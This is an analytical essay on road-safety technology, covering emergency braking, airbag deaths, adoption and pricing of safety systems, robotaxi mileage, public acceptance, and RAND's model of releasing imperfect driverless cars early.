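More expensive sensors did not reliably perform better in darkness. Of the eight small SUVs that IIHS tested at night, the two best each used a camera and radar, but two with only cameras did about as well as three others with both. The one car with only radar did as well at night as by day, but it was the worst of the eight by day.

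Newer cars seem to be better at avoiding pedestrians at night. Cars did so in 60% of the motoring group AAA's track tests in 2025, up from 0% in 2019, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. Crash records for those cars will take some years to accumulate. In AAA tests that Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026, three of four new cars still crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

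### Why halving crashes doesn't halve deaths

In 2016 IIHS estimated that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by about 40%, and that if every car had had it in 2013, there would have been at least 700,000 fewer rear-end crashes, which is 13% of all crashes reported to police. This implies that rear-end crashes are about a third of all reported crashes, but in NHTSA's statistics they are only about 7% of fatal ones, because most happen at low speed between two cars whose occupants are well protected.

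A system that cuts fatal rear-end crashes by 41.8% therefore prevents about 3% of road deaths. Pedestrians are about 18% of road deaths, so reducing their deaths by 10% adds a little under 2%. Emergency braking on every car would then prevent about 5% of road deaths, or nearly 7% using the more generous estimate of a 21% reduction in pedestrian deaths. Based on the 40,901 US road deaths in 2023, that is between about 2,000 and 2,800 lives a year. This is a lot of people, but a much smaller share of deaths than the headline that the brakes halve rear-end crashes might suggest.

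The calculation probably overstates how many deaths the brakes prevent. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve high speed or a drunk driver, which the systems aren't designed for, so the reduction in deaths alone could well be below 41.8%. IIHS also didn't include semitrailers or motorcycles in its test until 2024. More than 400 people a year die in rear-end crashes with semitrailers, and more than 200 motorcyclists die in rear impacts.

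The inequality requires both systems' effectiveness to be measured against the same baseline deaths. Suppose one system halves deaths in rear-end crashes, which make up 7% of all road deaths, and another cuts pedestrian deaths, which make up 18%, by a quarter. The second system prevents more deaths, 4.5% of the total compared with 3.5%, although the first is twice as effective against the deaths it targets.

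PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examines when cars with automatic emergency braking still hit the vehicle ahead. They are overrepresented in these crashes when the driver is older, the road curves, or the surface is wintry. This pattern doesn't directly measure effectiveness, and PARTS lists these as conditions to investigate. But it suggests that an average effectiveness estimate won't carry over well to a fleet with many older drivers or long winters.

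### How a safety system causes harm

The simplest way automatic braking can cause a death is by braking when nothing is in the way, which can lead to a rear-end crash. In 2024 NHTSA widened an investigation of Honda Accords and CR-Vs after people reported 47 crashes and 93 injuries that they blamed on unexpected braking. The investigation covered about 3 million vehicles, which works out to about 16 reported crashes per million vehicles over several years. The true number is surely higher, because many people don't file a complaint. But only about 1 in 100 rear-end crashes in the PARTS data involved a serious injury or a death, so false braking in current cars probably kills very few people.

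False braking could also distort the measurements. The usual method uses crashes in which a car is hit from behind as a stand-in for distance driven. If equipped cars have more of these crashes because they brake for nothing, the method overestimates their distance and the system looks better than it is. A 5% rise in such crashes would make a true 50% reduction measure as 52.4%. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* gives a 50% reduction using actual mileage and 48% using the usual method. False braking would push the second figure above the first, so these results show no sign of a large effect.

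The second way is that drivers who trust the system pay less attention. This seems to be a minor issue for emergency braking, which does nothing most of the time, but a serious one for systems that steer and control speed for long stretches. In a 2021 study by IIHS and MIT, only 20 volunteers drove for a month in cars that controlled their own speed, some of which also steered. By the end, drivers of the cars that also steered were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start.

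When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role. This count is not a crash rate, and it doesn't account for any crashes Autopilot prevented or for drivers who would have crashed anyway. Comparisons of crash rates are not encouraging. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving* reports that IIHS and HLDI found no clear safety benefit from partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars, although its writer thought the conclusions speculative.

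The third way is riskier driving by people who feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that US road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the safety equipment the government had required since the 1960s. Peltzman projected deaths without the rules from their earlier relationship with income, speed, alcohol and other factors, and found that actual deaths were no lower. He concluded that drivers had offset almost all the benefit. His figures over time also suggested that fewer people in cars died, but more pedestrians did.

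If that held in general, every system in this comparison would have a net effectiveness near zero, and the cheapest would always be best. Later tests mostly don't support it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) analyzed seat belt use in every US state and found that belts reduced deaths overall. The effect was smaller than NHTSA had assumed, but there was no significant sign that belted drivers endangered other people more.

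Anti-lock brakes are a better example for Peltzman's side. They worked very well on test tracks. But when a Munich taxi firm fitted them to part of its fleet in the 1980s, those taxis had about as many accidents as the rest, and observers who didn't know which taxis had the brakes rated their drivers as less careful. NHTSA's long-term evaluation in 2009 found that anti-lock brakes reduced all crashes by 6% in cars but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. Drivers who keep control of the steering in a panic may steer off the road, so riskier driving may not be the reason for that rise.

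Partial offsetting is therefore plausible, especially for features that drivers notice and use, such as better brakes, and less so for emergency braking, which is less noticeable. Estimates from field studies already include any offsetting in the crashes studied, so deducting it from the PARTS figure would count it twice. But these estimates can miss harm in other types of crash. For example, a study of anti-lock brakes that looked only at pedestrian crashes would miss any increase in other crashes.

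### The airbag record

Airbags are the best-documented case of a safety device that killed people. When they spread through American cars in the early 1990s, the federal standard required them to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a wall. A bag that can do this has to inflate quickly and forcefully, and it can kill anyone too close when it opens.

The people killed because they were too close to the airbag were mostly children. A baby in a rear-facing seat in the front had its head right next to the airbag, and braking before a crash threw unbelted children forward against the dashboard. Short drivers who sat close to the wheel also died. Many of these crashes were slow enough that everyone would probably have survived without an airbag.

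By November 1997 NHTSA had confirmed 87 such deaths and estimated that airbags had saved about 2,620 people, or about 30 for every person killed. But airbags had negative net effectiveness for children in the front seat. Charles Kahane's 1996 analysis for NHTSA found that children aged 12 and under were more likely to die in cars with a passenger airbag than in cars without one.

In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test for carmakers, who then reduced the force of their air bags by roughly 20% to 35%, mostly from model year 1998. NHTSA also let some owners install a switch to turn the bag off, and campaigned for children to ride in the back. Kahane's evaluation, published in 2006, found that the redesign cut children's risk of death in frontal crashes by 45%. It found no measurable loss of protection for adults, despite concern that weaker bags would save fewer unbelted ones.

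A 2000 rule required "advanced" airbags, phased in between 2003 and 2006. Carmakers had to test with dummies of a baby, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman, as well as the average man. For a child, the bag must either inflate gently enough to be safe or stay off, usually because a seat sensor detects a light occupant.

NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to airbags. Nearly 90% of these deaths were in vehicles from before model year 1998, though some of the later improvement came from parents moving children to the back seat. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017. The deaths they caused equal about 0.6% of that number, though the two figures cover different periods.

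NHTSA could count these deaths because they looked unusual, such as a child dying of head and neck injuries in a 10 mph crash, and investigators examined them one by one. They couldn't have found 87 deaths by looking at the national total, which was above 40,000 a year.

### Splitting the running example

System A's net effectiveness of 30% and System B's of 60% now need splitting into their two parts. If every one of the million cars has the system, the year's figures are:

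| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Prevented | 34 | 61 |
| Missed | 66 | 39 |
| Caused | 4 | 1 |
| Residual harm (missed plus caused) | 70 | 40 |
| Net lives saved | 30 | 60 |

A causes one death for every 8.5 it prevents, more than three times the rate for early airbags. B causes one for every 61. The numbers of deaths caused, 4 for A and 1 for B, are hard to estimate. How much these deaths should count against A, beyond the subtraction already made, is a moral question for a later section.

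Suppose investigators can examine every death and tell whether the system caused it. A caused share of 1% means one such death per million car-years (a million cars on the road for one year), and a share of 4% means four. A trial with 10,000 cars for a year would average 0.04 deaths caused by A, so it would have a 96% chance of recording none. Even with no caused deaths, a trial would need 750,000 car-years to rule out a 4% share with 95% confidence.

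Over two million car-years, we would expect a system to cause two deaths at 1% and eight at 4%. If the regulator acts when it finds six or more, it will wrongly act against a 1% system less than 2% of the time and detect a 4% system about 81% of the time. The test is workable, but it needs as many cars as a successful model sells over several years.

Without investigators to identify the deaths A causes, estimating them takes far more data. If A caused 1 death a year instead of 4 but still prevented 34, the total would be 67 deaths instead of 70. Telling those totals apart with similar reliability takes about 68 million car-years, even if the 67 is already known exactly. If A prevented 30 deaths and caused none, the total would still be 70, so no amount of data on total deaths could distinguish that case from one where A prevents 34 and causes 4.

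The cheaper system produces the evidence sooner, but more cars need fixing by then. If a carmaker puts A on a million new cars a year, those cars reach two million car-years after about two years. By then two million cars have the system, and it has probably caused about eight deaths and prevented about 68. B, on 250,000 new cars a year, takes four years to reach two million car-years, with one million cars on the road. A software fix may take weeks, but a recall to fit a new sensor can take years, and some owners never bring the car in.

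These sample sizes are also based on the assumption that a system causes deaths at the same rate throughout its life, but Takata's airbags became more dangerous with age. Years of heat and humidity broke down the chemical that inflated them, and some inflators exploded and sprayed metal at occupants. The first known US death was in 2009, in a Honda from model year 2001, and NHTSA has since confirmed at least 28. Two million car-years in new cars would probably not have revealed the defect.

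## Estimating how far a lower price spreads the system

A system's net effectiveness matters only in cars that have it, so the comparison also needs an estimate of coverage. Several steps lie between the cost of a part and the deaths it could prevent, and a cheap system can lose its advantage at any of them. People who argue for the cheaper system tend to overlook these steps and assume that low cost ensures wide coverage.

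### From the cost of a part to coverage

A buyer pays more than the part costs the maker, because the price also covers design, warranty claims, the dealer and profit. American regulators usually assume that each dollar of parts adds about $1.50 to the price of a car. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) of new fuel economy standards also assumes that carmakers pass the whole cost on to buyers. That seems fair when every carmaker faces the same rule. But a company acting alone can absorb some of the cost to keep a model under $30,000, or charge far more than the part costs because the people who want it can afford it.

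Carmakers also decide what the system comes with, and Goodall notes that they sell many features in optional packages. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, was standard on 15% of 2020 model-year vehicles and optional on another 55%. It was therefore available on 70% of them, but that figure is a poor guide to how many had it. If a carmaker puts a $500 braking system in a $3,000 package with leather seats and bigger wheels, a buyer who wants only the braking system must pay $3,000.

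It's hard to find out which cars have which driver assistance features. No US law requires carmakers to report them, and a car's identification number doesn't encode them. Texas police record automation on crash reports, but they marked it on only 0.23% of vehicles between March 2023 and July 2024, which is far below the real share. The best estimates come from HLDI, the insurers' data institute, which combines registration records with samples that some carmakers supply.

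HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) explains that crash avoidance systems first appeared on a small number of luxury vehicles, and that a feature typically takes decades to reach most cars on the road. Emergency braking was on 18% of registered vehicles in 2021. HLDI predicted 43% for 2026, although nearly every new car now has it, and doesn't expect 95% until 2045, according to Automotive Fleet. For rear cameras, it predicted 71% in 2026 and 95% in 2039. Goodall compared HLDI's 2018 predictions for 2022 with its later estimates and found them very accurate, so these forecasts deserve some trust. HLDI warns that features could spread faster than predicted if regulators add mandates.

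Drivers then have to leave the system on. The shares below come from Goodall's paper, and the last column multiplies the other two.

| Feature | US vehicles with it, 2022 | Drivers who leave it on | Vehicles with it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 22% | 93% | 20% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 16% | 57% | 9% |
| Lane departure prevention | 15% | 8% | 1% |

The switched-on rates are rough because they come only from dealerships around Washington, D.C. The PARTS crash estimates already account for drivers switching systems off, so they should be paired with the first column. Annoyance seems to explain much of the difference in switched-on rates. Drivers keep forward collision warnings on when they understand them and get few false alarms, and they turn off lane alerts that bother them. A cheap sensor that gives more false alarms can therefore make a system less effective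 and lead more drivers to turn it off.

The last step is to estimate how many deaths the equipped cars would prevent, which depends on who buys them. In *Vehicle safety characteristics in vulnerable driver populations*, Metzger and colleagues (2020) found that the youngest drivers, the oldest drivers and people from poor neighbourhoods in New Jersey tended to have older cars with fewer safety features. New drivers crash often, and old people are more likely to die when they crash. If the same pattern holds for braking systems, the first 20% of cars to get one will cover less than 20% of baseline deaths. A low price helps by getting the system to these drivers sooner. This may be the best argument for the cheaper system, and it gets less attention than the number of cars equipped.

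### When buyers choose and when the law chooses

Suppose a carmaker offers either System A or System B as an option in the fleet of a million cars with 100 baseline deaths a year, and buyers have an average risk of dying in a crash. If 40% of them buy A at $500, it saves 100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 lives a year. If 15% buy B at $2,000, it saves 100 × 0.15 × 0.6 = 9. B would save as many lives as A if 20% of buyers chose it.

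If a law requires one of the two systems on every new car, A saves 30 lives a year and B saves 60 once older cars are off the road.

| Who decides | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, at full price | 12 | 9 |
| Buyers, with $300 off B | 12 | 12 |
| The law | 30 | 60 |

The middle row is based on a guess that uptake falls in a straight line from 40% at $500 to 15% at $2,000. On that guess, 20% of buyers would take a system that costs $1,700. A $300 subsidy on 200,000 cars would cost $60 million, which is small next to what the buyers themselves spend. Some buyers would surely pay more for a system that works twice as well, so the real gap could be smaller.

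Which system saves more lives can also depend on how many drivers keep it switched on. If false alarms lead 30% of A's drivers to switch it off, but only 5% of B's, coverage drops to 28% for A and about 14% for B. A then saves 8.4 lives and B about 8.6.

A law could instead make A the minimum and leave B as an option. If 15% of buyers still paid for B, the fleet would save 34.5 lives a year, which is more than under a plain mandate for A but well short of 60. The 15% figure looks optimistic, since someone whose car already has A gains less from paying another $1,500 for B.

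Whoever controls adoption can therefore reverse the result of the comparison without changing either system. If a carmaker sells B only on its most expensive models, few people will buy it, and the carmaker can then cite the low sales as evidence that people prefer A. A regulator who uses those sales as a forecast makes the same mistake in good faith, because sales to people who are free to refuse B are almost no guide to coverage under a mandate.

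Legislators and agencies can still refuse to mandate B, and cost is a common reason. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics, including some in Congress, say advanced safety technology is pushing up the price of new cars.

### Dearer new cars keep old cars on the road

When new cars cost more, some people keep the car they have. Used cars become more valuable, so owners repair them instead of scrapping them, and the fleet gets older. Older cars protect people less in a crash and have fewer features that prevent one. A safety mandate can therefore lead to some deaths among people who don't buy a new car. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in 1982 for exhaust emissions rules.

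A new car in the United States costs about $50,000 on average, so B adds 4% to the price. NHTSA assumes a price elasticity of −0.4, meaning a 1% rise in price reduces sales by 0.4%. Sales would then fall by roughly 1.6%, and eventually about 16,000 cars in the fleet of a million would be old ones that their owners would otherwise have replaced. If these cars have no system and are 30% more dangerous than average, they would account for about 2.1 deaths a year, compared with 0.6 if they were new cars with B.

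The side effect therefore reduces the number of lives the mandate saves by about 1.4 a year, from 60 to 58.6. The reduction for A is about 0.2. Roughly a third of new-car sales would have to disappear before a mandate for B saved no more lives than a mandate for A. The average hides differences between buyers, because $2,000 is 9% of the price of a $22,000 car, and people shopping for the cheapest new cars are probably the most likely to keep their old car instead.

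NHTSA models all this in more detail for its fuel economy standards. The agency first estimates how much fuel-saving technology adds to the price of a new vehicle, and subtracts what the buyer would save on fuel in the first three years. It uses the elasticity to convert this net price change into a change in sales. It then estimates how likely a used vehicle of each age and body type is to stay in service at the new prices. Finally, it keeps total miles driven the same under every policy, except for "rebound" miles, the extra driving people do when fuel costs less per mile. If fewer people buy new cars, the model therefore shifts those miles to used ones.

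In September 2026 the agency finalised weaker standards, lowering the target for model year 2031 from 50.4 to 34.9 miles per gallon, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). In *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises that the change will take $1,300 off the average new car and save 1,900 lives "by encouraging new car sales".

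The agency's analysis of the proposed version, published in December 2025, gives a different reason for most of the lives. These are its estimates for 2024 to 2050:

| Cause | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| People drive less because fuel costs them more per mile | −1,528 |
| More new cars and fewer old ones | −66 |
| Changes in vehicle weight | +27 |
| Total | −1,567 |

About 4% of the lives saved come from newer cars. If the final total divides the same way, new-car sales account for about 80 of the 1,900. Nearly all the rest are saved because people travel less. That does reduce deaths, but it has little to do with anyone affording a safer car, and the agency separately counts the lost travel as a cost to buyers.

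Economists have objected to this modelling before. In 2018 the government claimed that an earlier rollback would prevent about 12,700 deaths. Bento, Gillingham, Jacobsen and colleagues replied in *Flawed analyses of U.S. auto fuel economy standards* (2018) that its model shrank the fleet by about six million vehicles when new cars got cheaper, although lower prices should make the fleet grow. The smaller fleet drove fewer miles in the model, which reduced the predicted deaths. NHTSA later estimated that the final version of that rollback would prevent about 3,300 deaths.

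Most criticism of the current rule is about issues other than safety. ACEEE (2026), an energy efficiency group, objects that the rule will raise costs for families and that the agency left plug-in vehicles out of its baseline. The second objection also matters for safety. Because the agency's sales forecast excludes electric cars, it can't show whether cheaper petrol cars attract people who would have kept an old car or people who would have bought a new electric one. Only sales to the first group make the fleet younger. NADA (2026), the car dealers' association, argues that lower prices will speed up fleet turnover and give more people the latest safety features. It is probably right about the direction, but the effect is tiny according to the agency's own figures.

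Those figures are useful for judging safety mandates. Cutting technology costs by about $930 a car (somewhat less after the lost fuel savings) saves 66 lives over 27 years, or between two and three a year. NHTSA's braking rule adds about $23 a car and should save at least 360 lives a year. Even if the agency has underestimated the effect of price by a factor of ten, the braking rule would save far more lives than its added price would lose. A $2,000 mandate that prevented very few deaths might lose more lives than it saved.

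### What people would use instead

The comparisons so far have been between a car with a system and a similar car without one. But a higher price sometimes makes people travel in a different way, and the comparison then has to include how they travel instead.

In the United States a child under two can fly on a parent's lap. A child seat would protect the child better in a survivable crash, but the parents would usually have to buy another ticket to have a place for it. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimates that requiring child seats could prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the air. If more than about 5% to 10% of the families drove instead, the extra deaths on the road could exceed the deaths prevented.

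They also found that each dollar the rule added to the cost of a family's round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost per death prevented. At $200 a trip, that is about $1.3 billion per death prevented, so the rule looks like poor value even if no family chooses to drive instead.

The Federal Aviation Administration decided in 2005 not to require child seats on planes, giving the switch to driving as its reason, though it still urges parents to use a seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and had recommended the rule, doubted that enough families would drive to cancel the benefit. The disagreement is over the share of families who would switch, which nobody can observe without trying the rule. The decision looks sound to me mainly because the rule could save only 0.4 lives a year, and very little extra driving would cancel that gain. If it could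 save 40 lives a year, the same few extra road deaths would hardly matter.

Substitution is an argument for the less safe product in India, where a cheap car may replace a scooter. Tata launched the Nano in 2009 at a base price of about 100,000 rupees, then around $2,000. Ratan Tata, the company's chairman, said the idea came from seeing whole families riding on one scooter. In 2014 Global NCAP, a charity that crash-tests cars, ran the Nano and four other popular small cars into a barrier at 64 km/h, and all five got zero stars for protecting adults. The Nano's body held up so badly that the testers said airbags would not have helped much.

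Defenders of very cheap cars say the test should compare them with two-wheelers. Riders of two-wheelers made up about 44% of India's road deaths in 2022. In the United States, a motorcyclist is more than 20 times as likely to die per mile as someone in a car. R. C. Bhargava, chairman of the carmaker Maruti Suzuki, made the same argument against a later proposal to require six airbags in every car, saying it would keep families on two-wheelers.

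Selling a cheaper, less safe car can reduce deaths overall if enough of its buyers would otherwise ride motorcycles. Suppose the risk of death for a given trip is 10 on a motorcycle, 1 in a zero-star car and 0.5 in a decent one. A family that switches from a motorcycle to the zero-star car removes 9 units of risk, while a family that buys it instead of the decent car adds half a unit. Total risk stays the same if one buyer in 19 would otherwise have ridden a motorcycle and the rest would have bought the decent car.

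That is an easy standard to meet, but there are two problems with it. A car is more dangerous than a scooter to people on foot, and a family with a car may travel further. The bigger problem is that few of the expected motorcyclists bought a Nano. Tata had built a factory for 250,000 Nanos a year but sold about 75,000 in the best year, and in June 2018 it built only one. The low price was supposed to spread the car, but it seems to have put buyers off. Ratan Tata later said that marketing it as the cheapest car had been a mistake, because people didn't want to be seen in one.

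Global NCAP replied that basic protection need not cost much. It found that two of the five cars, the Ford Figo and the Volkswagen Polo, had sound bodies and mainly lacked airbags. Volkswagen then made airbags standard in India, and the Polo got four stars. When a fix is that cheap, very few buyers will go back to a motorcycle because of it, so the substitution argument is weak. It is much stronger against a rule that adds 20% to the price.

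### Counting miles instead of cars

Cars that spend more time on the road are involved in more crashes, so a system's coverage depends on how far the cars equipped with it travel. Kovaceva and colleagues define market penetration as the share of vehicles in traffic that have the system, which is closer to what we need than the share of registered vehicles. The two shares differ a little for private cars, because new cars travel further each year than old ones, and a lot for driverless taxis.

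In the summer of 2025, Waymo had about 1,500 robotaxis, which drove more than 2 million miles a week with no human driver. That is about 1,300 miles a week for each car, or 69,000 a year. The average American car or light truck drives about 11,000 miles a year. Waymo's fleet has grown since, but if each car still drives as much, one robotaxi covers roughly as many miles as six private cars.

A fleet of 100,000 such taxis would make up about 0.035% of the country's roughly 285 million cars and light trucks. It would drive 6.9 billion miles a year, about 0.2% of the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive. Its share of miles would be about six times its share of vehicles, but still very small.

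Counting each robotaxi as six private cars probably overstates its effect on deaths. Robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, on the way to the next passenger, and those miles don't replace anyone's driving. If 40% of their miles are empty, each robotaxi replaces the driving of fewer than four private cars. Robotaxis also work mostly in cities, and rural roads have about one and a half times as many deaths per mile driven as urban roads. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is safer than a car, while others would have driven home drunk. Replacing a drunk driver's trip saves far more lives on average than replacing a typical trip, but there is little data on how many drunk drivers' trips robotaxis replace.

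High mileage also changes which system is the better buy. In the running example, 10,000 private cars account for one baseline death a year, so 10,000 taxis that drive six times as far account for six, and B prevents 3.6 of them. A would have to be on 120,000 private cars to prevent as many. Taxis wear out sooner, so the difference is smaller over a vehicle's lifetime. If a taxi lasts 5 years and a private car 15, B on a taxi costs about $1.1 million per life saved, the same as A on a private car, so an expensive system can be a good use of money on a small number of high-mileage vehicles.

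### Whether people will accept it

Many people say they wouldn't buy or ride in a driverless car unless it were far safer than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that people would tolerate the risk only if the cars were four to five times as safe as human drivers, which corresponds to a net effectiveness of 75% to 80%. A, at 1.4 times as safe, and B, at 2.5 times, would both fall well short.

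*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 participants, of why people demand such high levels of safety from self-driving cars. One reason is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is 30% safer than the average driver may seem less safe to them than driving themselves. The other is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's judgment even when it is as good as a person's. Both proved hard to change. The researchers worry that these demands will delay cars that would save lives, and they suggest that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

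The case for the cheaper system assumes that more people will use it. But if people want a car to be four times as safe and the cheap one is only twice as safe, few may use it despite its low price. People presumably demand less of emergency braking, because it leaves the human in charge and most drivers never notice it.

Surveys may overstate public reluctance, though. In early 2025 the motoring group AAA found that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and only 13% would trust one. That spring Waymo was selling about 250,000 rides a week. In San Francisco, where residents see the cars every day, support for robotaxis rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025 in polls by the local political group GrowSF. People seem to become more comfortable with the cars as they get used to them, provided nothing goes badly wrong.

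One company's crash can make people more afraid of self-driving cars in general. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The share of US drivers who told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% a few months before the crash to 73% soon after it, although they had learned nothing new about cars from Waymo or other companies. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes how people generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more readily than from one person's mistake to other people.

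In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her too and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators thought the company had withheld footage of the dragging, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept operating and grew, so one company's crash doesn't always hurt the others, and how a company behaves afterwards probably matters as much as the crash.

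Still, the more often a system crashes, the more it can damage trust in its competitors. Suppose 30% of the cars in the running example have A, another 10% have B, and all of them have average risk. A saves 9 lives a year and B saves 6. On the earlier split of prevented and caused deaths, A causes about 1.2 deaths a year and B about 0.1, so nearly all the frightening stories will be about A. If one of those stories leads a third of the owners of both systems to switch them off, 5 more people die each year, 2 of whom B would have saved. A fair estimate of A's effect would subtract those 2 lives from A's total. Almost nobody does this, and it would be hard to do well, because we don't know how large the next drop in trust will be or how long it will last.

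## A weaker system now or a stronger one later

A weaker system can reach more cars because it is cheaper or because it is ready sooner. Cars last about 15 years, so each year spent waiting for a better system puts another year's worth of new cars on the road with neither system. Whether the better system makes up for those lost years depends on how quickly new cars replace old ones.

### How long B takes to catch up

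Suppose owners replace one fifteenth of the million cars each year, and every new car comes with whichever system is available. Each year's batch of about 67,000 cars would account for 6.7 of the 100 baseline deaths a year. System A would prevent 2 of those deaths a year for as long as the batch stays on the road, and System B would prevent 4.

If carmakers put A on new cars now, it saves 2 lives in the first year, 4 in the second, and 30 a year from year 15, when every car has it. If they wait five years for B, it saves nobody until year 6, when it saves 4 lives, then 8 in year 7, and 60 a year from year 20. Both choices save 20 lives in year 10, and B saves more in every later year. But A has saved 50 more lives in total by the end of year 10, and B's total doesn't pass A's until year 17.

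| Lives saved by the end of | A now, never B | Nothing, then B after five years | A now, then B after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Year 10 | 110 | 60 | 140 |
| Year 15 | 240 | 220 | 350 |
| Year 17 | 300 | 312 | 456 |
| Year 20 | 390 | 480 | 630 |

The date when B catches up with A depends heavily on the wait. If B were two years away, it would pass A in year 7. If it were ten years away, it would pass A in year 28. Even if two people agree on every number, one who compares the totals after ten years will choose A and one who compares them after thirty will choose B.

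Carmakers can do better than either option by fitting A for five years and switching to B when it arrives, as the last column of the table shows. The five batches sold before the switch then carry A instead of nothing. Each batch saves 30 lives over its 15 years on the road, so this plan saves 150 more lives than waiting for B. Fitting A to these batches costs $167 million, or $1.1 million per life saved, the same as fitting A to the whole fleet.

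### How fitting A could delay B

The 150 lives are a real gain only if B still arrives on time. Each year that A holds up B, another batch of cars gets A when it could have had B, which costs 30 lives. The gain is therefore gone if having A delays B by more than five further years. The general rule is

longest tolerable delay = length of the wait × net effectiveness of A ÷ (net effectiveness of B − net effectiveness of A)

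The tolerable delay depends heavily on the gap between the systems. With a five-year wait for the stronger system, deploying one that prevents 10% of deaths now saves more lives overall only if it delays one that prevents 90% by less than about seven months. For systems that prevent 98% and 99%, the limit is 490 years. Discounting lengthens the tolerable delay because A saves lives earlier. For A and B, it rises to just under six years at a 3% discount rate and about seven and a half at 7%.

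Nobody knows the delay in advance, but a rough probability is enough to compare the options. If there is a one in four chance that A delays B by ten years, the expected loss is 75 lives, half of what A gains. The expected loss would equal the gain if the chance were one in two.

Economists call it lock-in when an early choice makes a later, better one harder. This can happen with cars because engineers settle the wiring, computers and sensor positions years before a car goes on sale, and a better system may need all three to change. When NHTSA proposed its braking standard, carmakers objected that it would force them to reopen hardware and software decisions on vehicles already in development. They also said some cars' electrical systems couldn't handle more sensors and the extra data.

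Another cause is that once every new car has some version of a feature, the problem looks solved to regulators, and an agency with many overdue rules will work on something else. Buyers can have the same effect. Someone who already has A gains less from paying for B, so a supplier developing B may expect fewer customers.

Selling A can also make B available sooner. Large sales of A make cameras, radar and computers cheaper, and B may need the same parts. Engineers can also learn what A misses from the crash records of cars that have it. If B is mostly better software, carmakers might be able to send it to cars that already have A, and the early batches would then save far more than 30 lives each. Lock-in is much more likely when B needs a part that carmakers left out of A.

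### RAND's model of waiting for better driverless cars

The best-known study of this question is *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a policy research institute. They compared allowing driverless cars to go on sale once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Across about 500 scenarios, they varied how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

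In one scenario, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, they drive 80% of all miles by 2060, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are already nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

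RAND's explanation assumes that driving software improves with experience, so cars that millions of people use should get safer faster than a small test fleet. Critics are most likely to doubt this assumption, since a million miles on the same dry motorway may improve the software very little.

A rough reconstruction suggests that learning matters less to the result than RAND's account implies. It assumes 53,000 baseline deaths a year, because RAND expects travel to grow, and has adoption and safety both rise linearly. Release in 2020 then saves about 1.11 million lives and release in 2040 saves about 570,000, both within 2% of RAND's totals. Without the learning advantage, the early cars become 90% safer only in 2040, the same year as cars kept in testing, but early release still saves about 1.09 million lives. Nearly all of its advantage comes from adoption, because by 2040 driverless cars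 cover 40% of miles in one scenario and none in the other.

Whether the early cars keep improving at all matters much more. If they stayed 10% safer than humans, they would save about 127,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than waiting for the 2040 release would. To match that release without improving, they would have to be at least 45% safer from the start. So the case for early release is strong if cars sold at 10% safer go on to reach 90%, and weak if the early design can't improve much.

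Kalra and Groves acknowledge that their numbers leave out a public backlash. Kalra says that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right release point is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the reconstruction, waiting would be better only if a backlash soon after the 2020 release kept driverless cars off the roads until about 2035, assuming adoption then restarted at the same slow pace. One company's crash has so far delayed the industry by far less than that.

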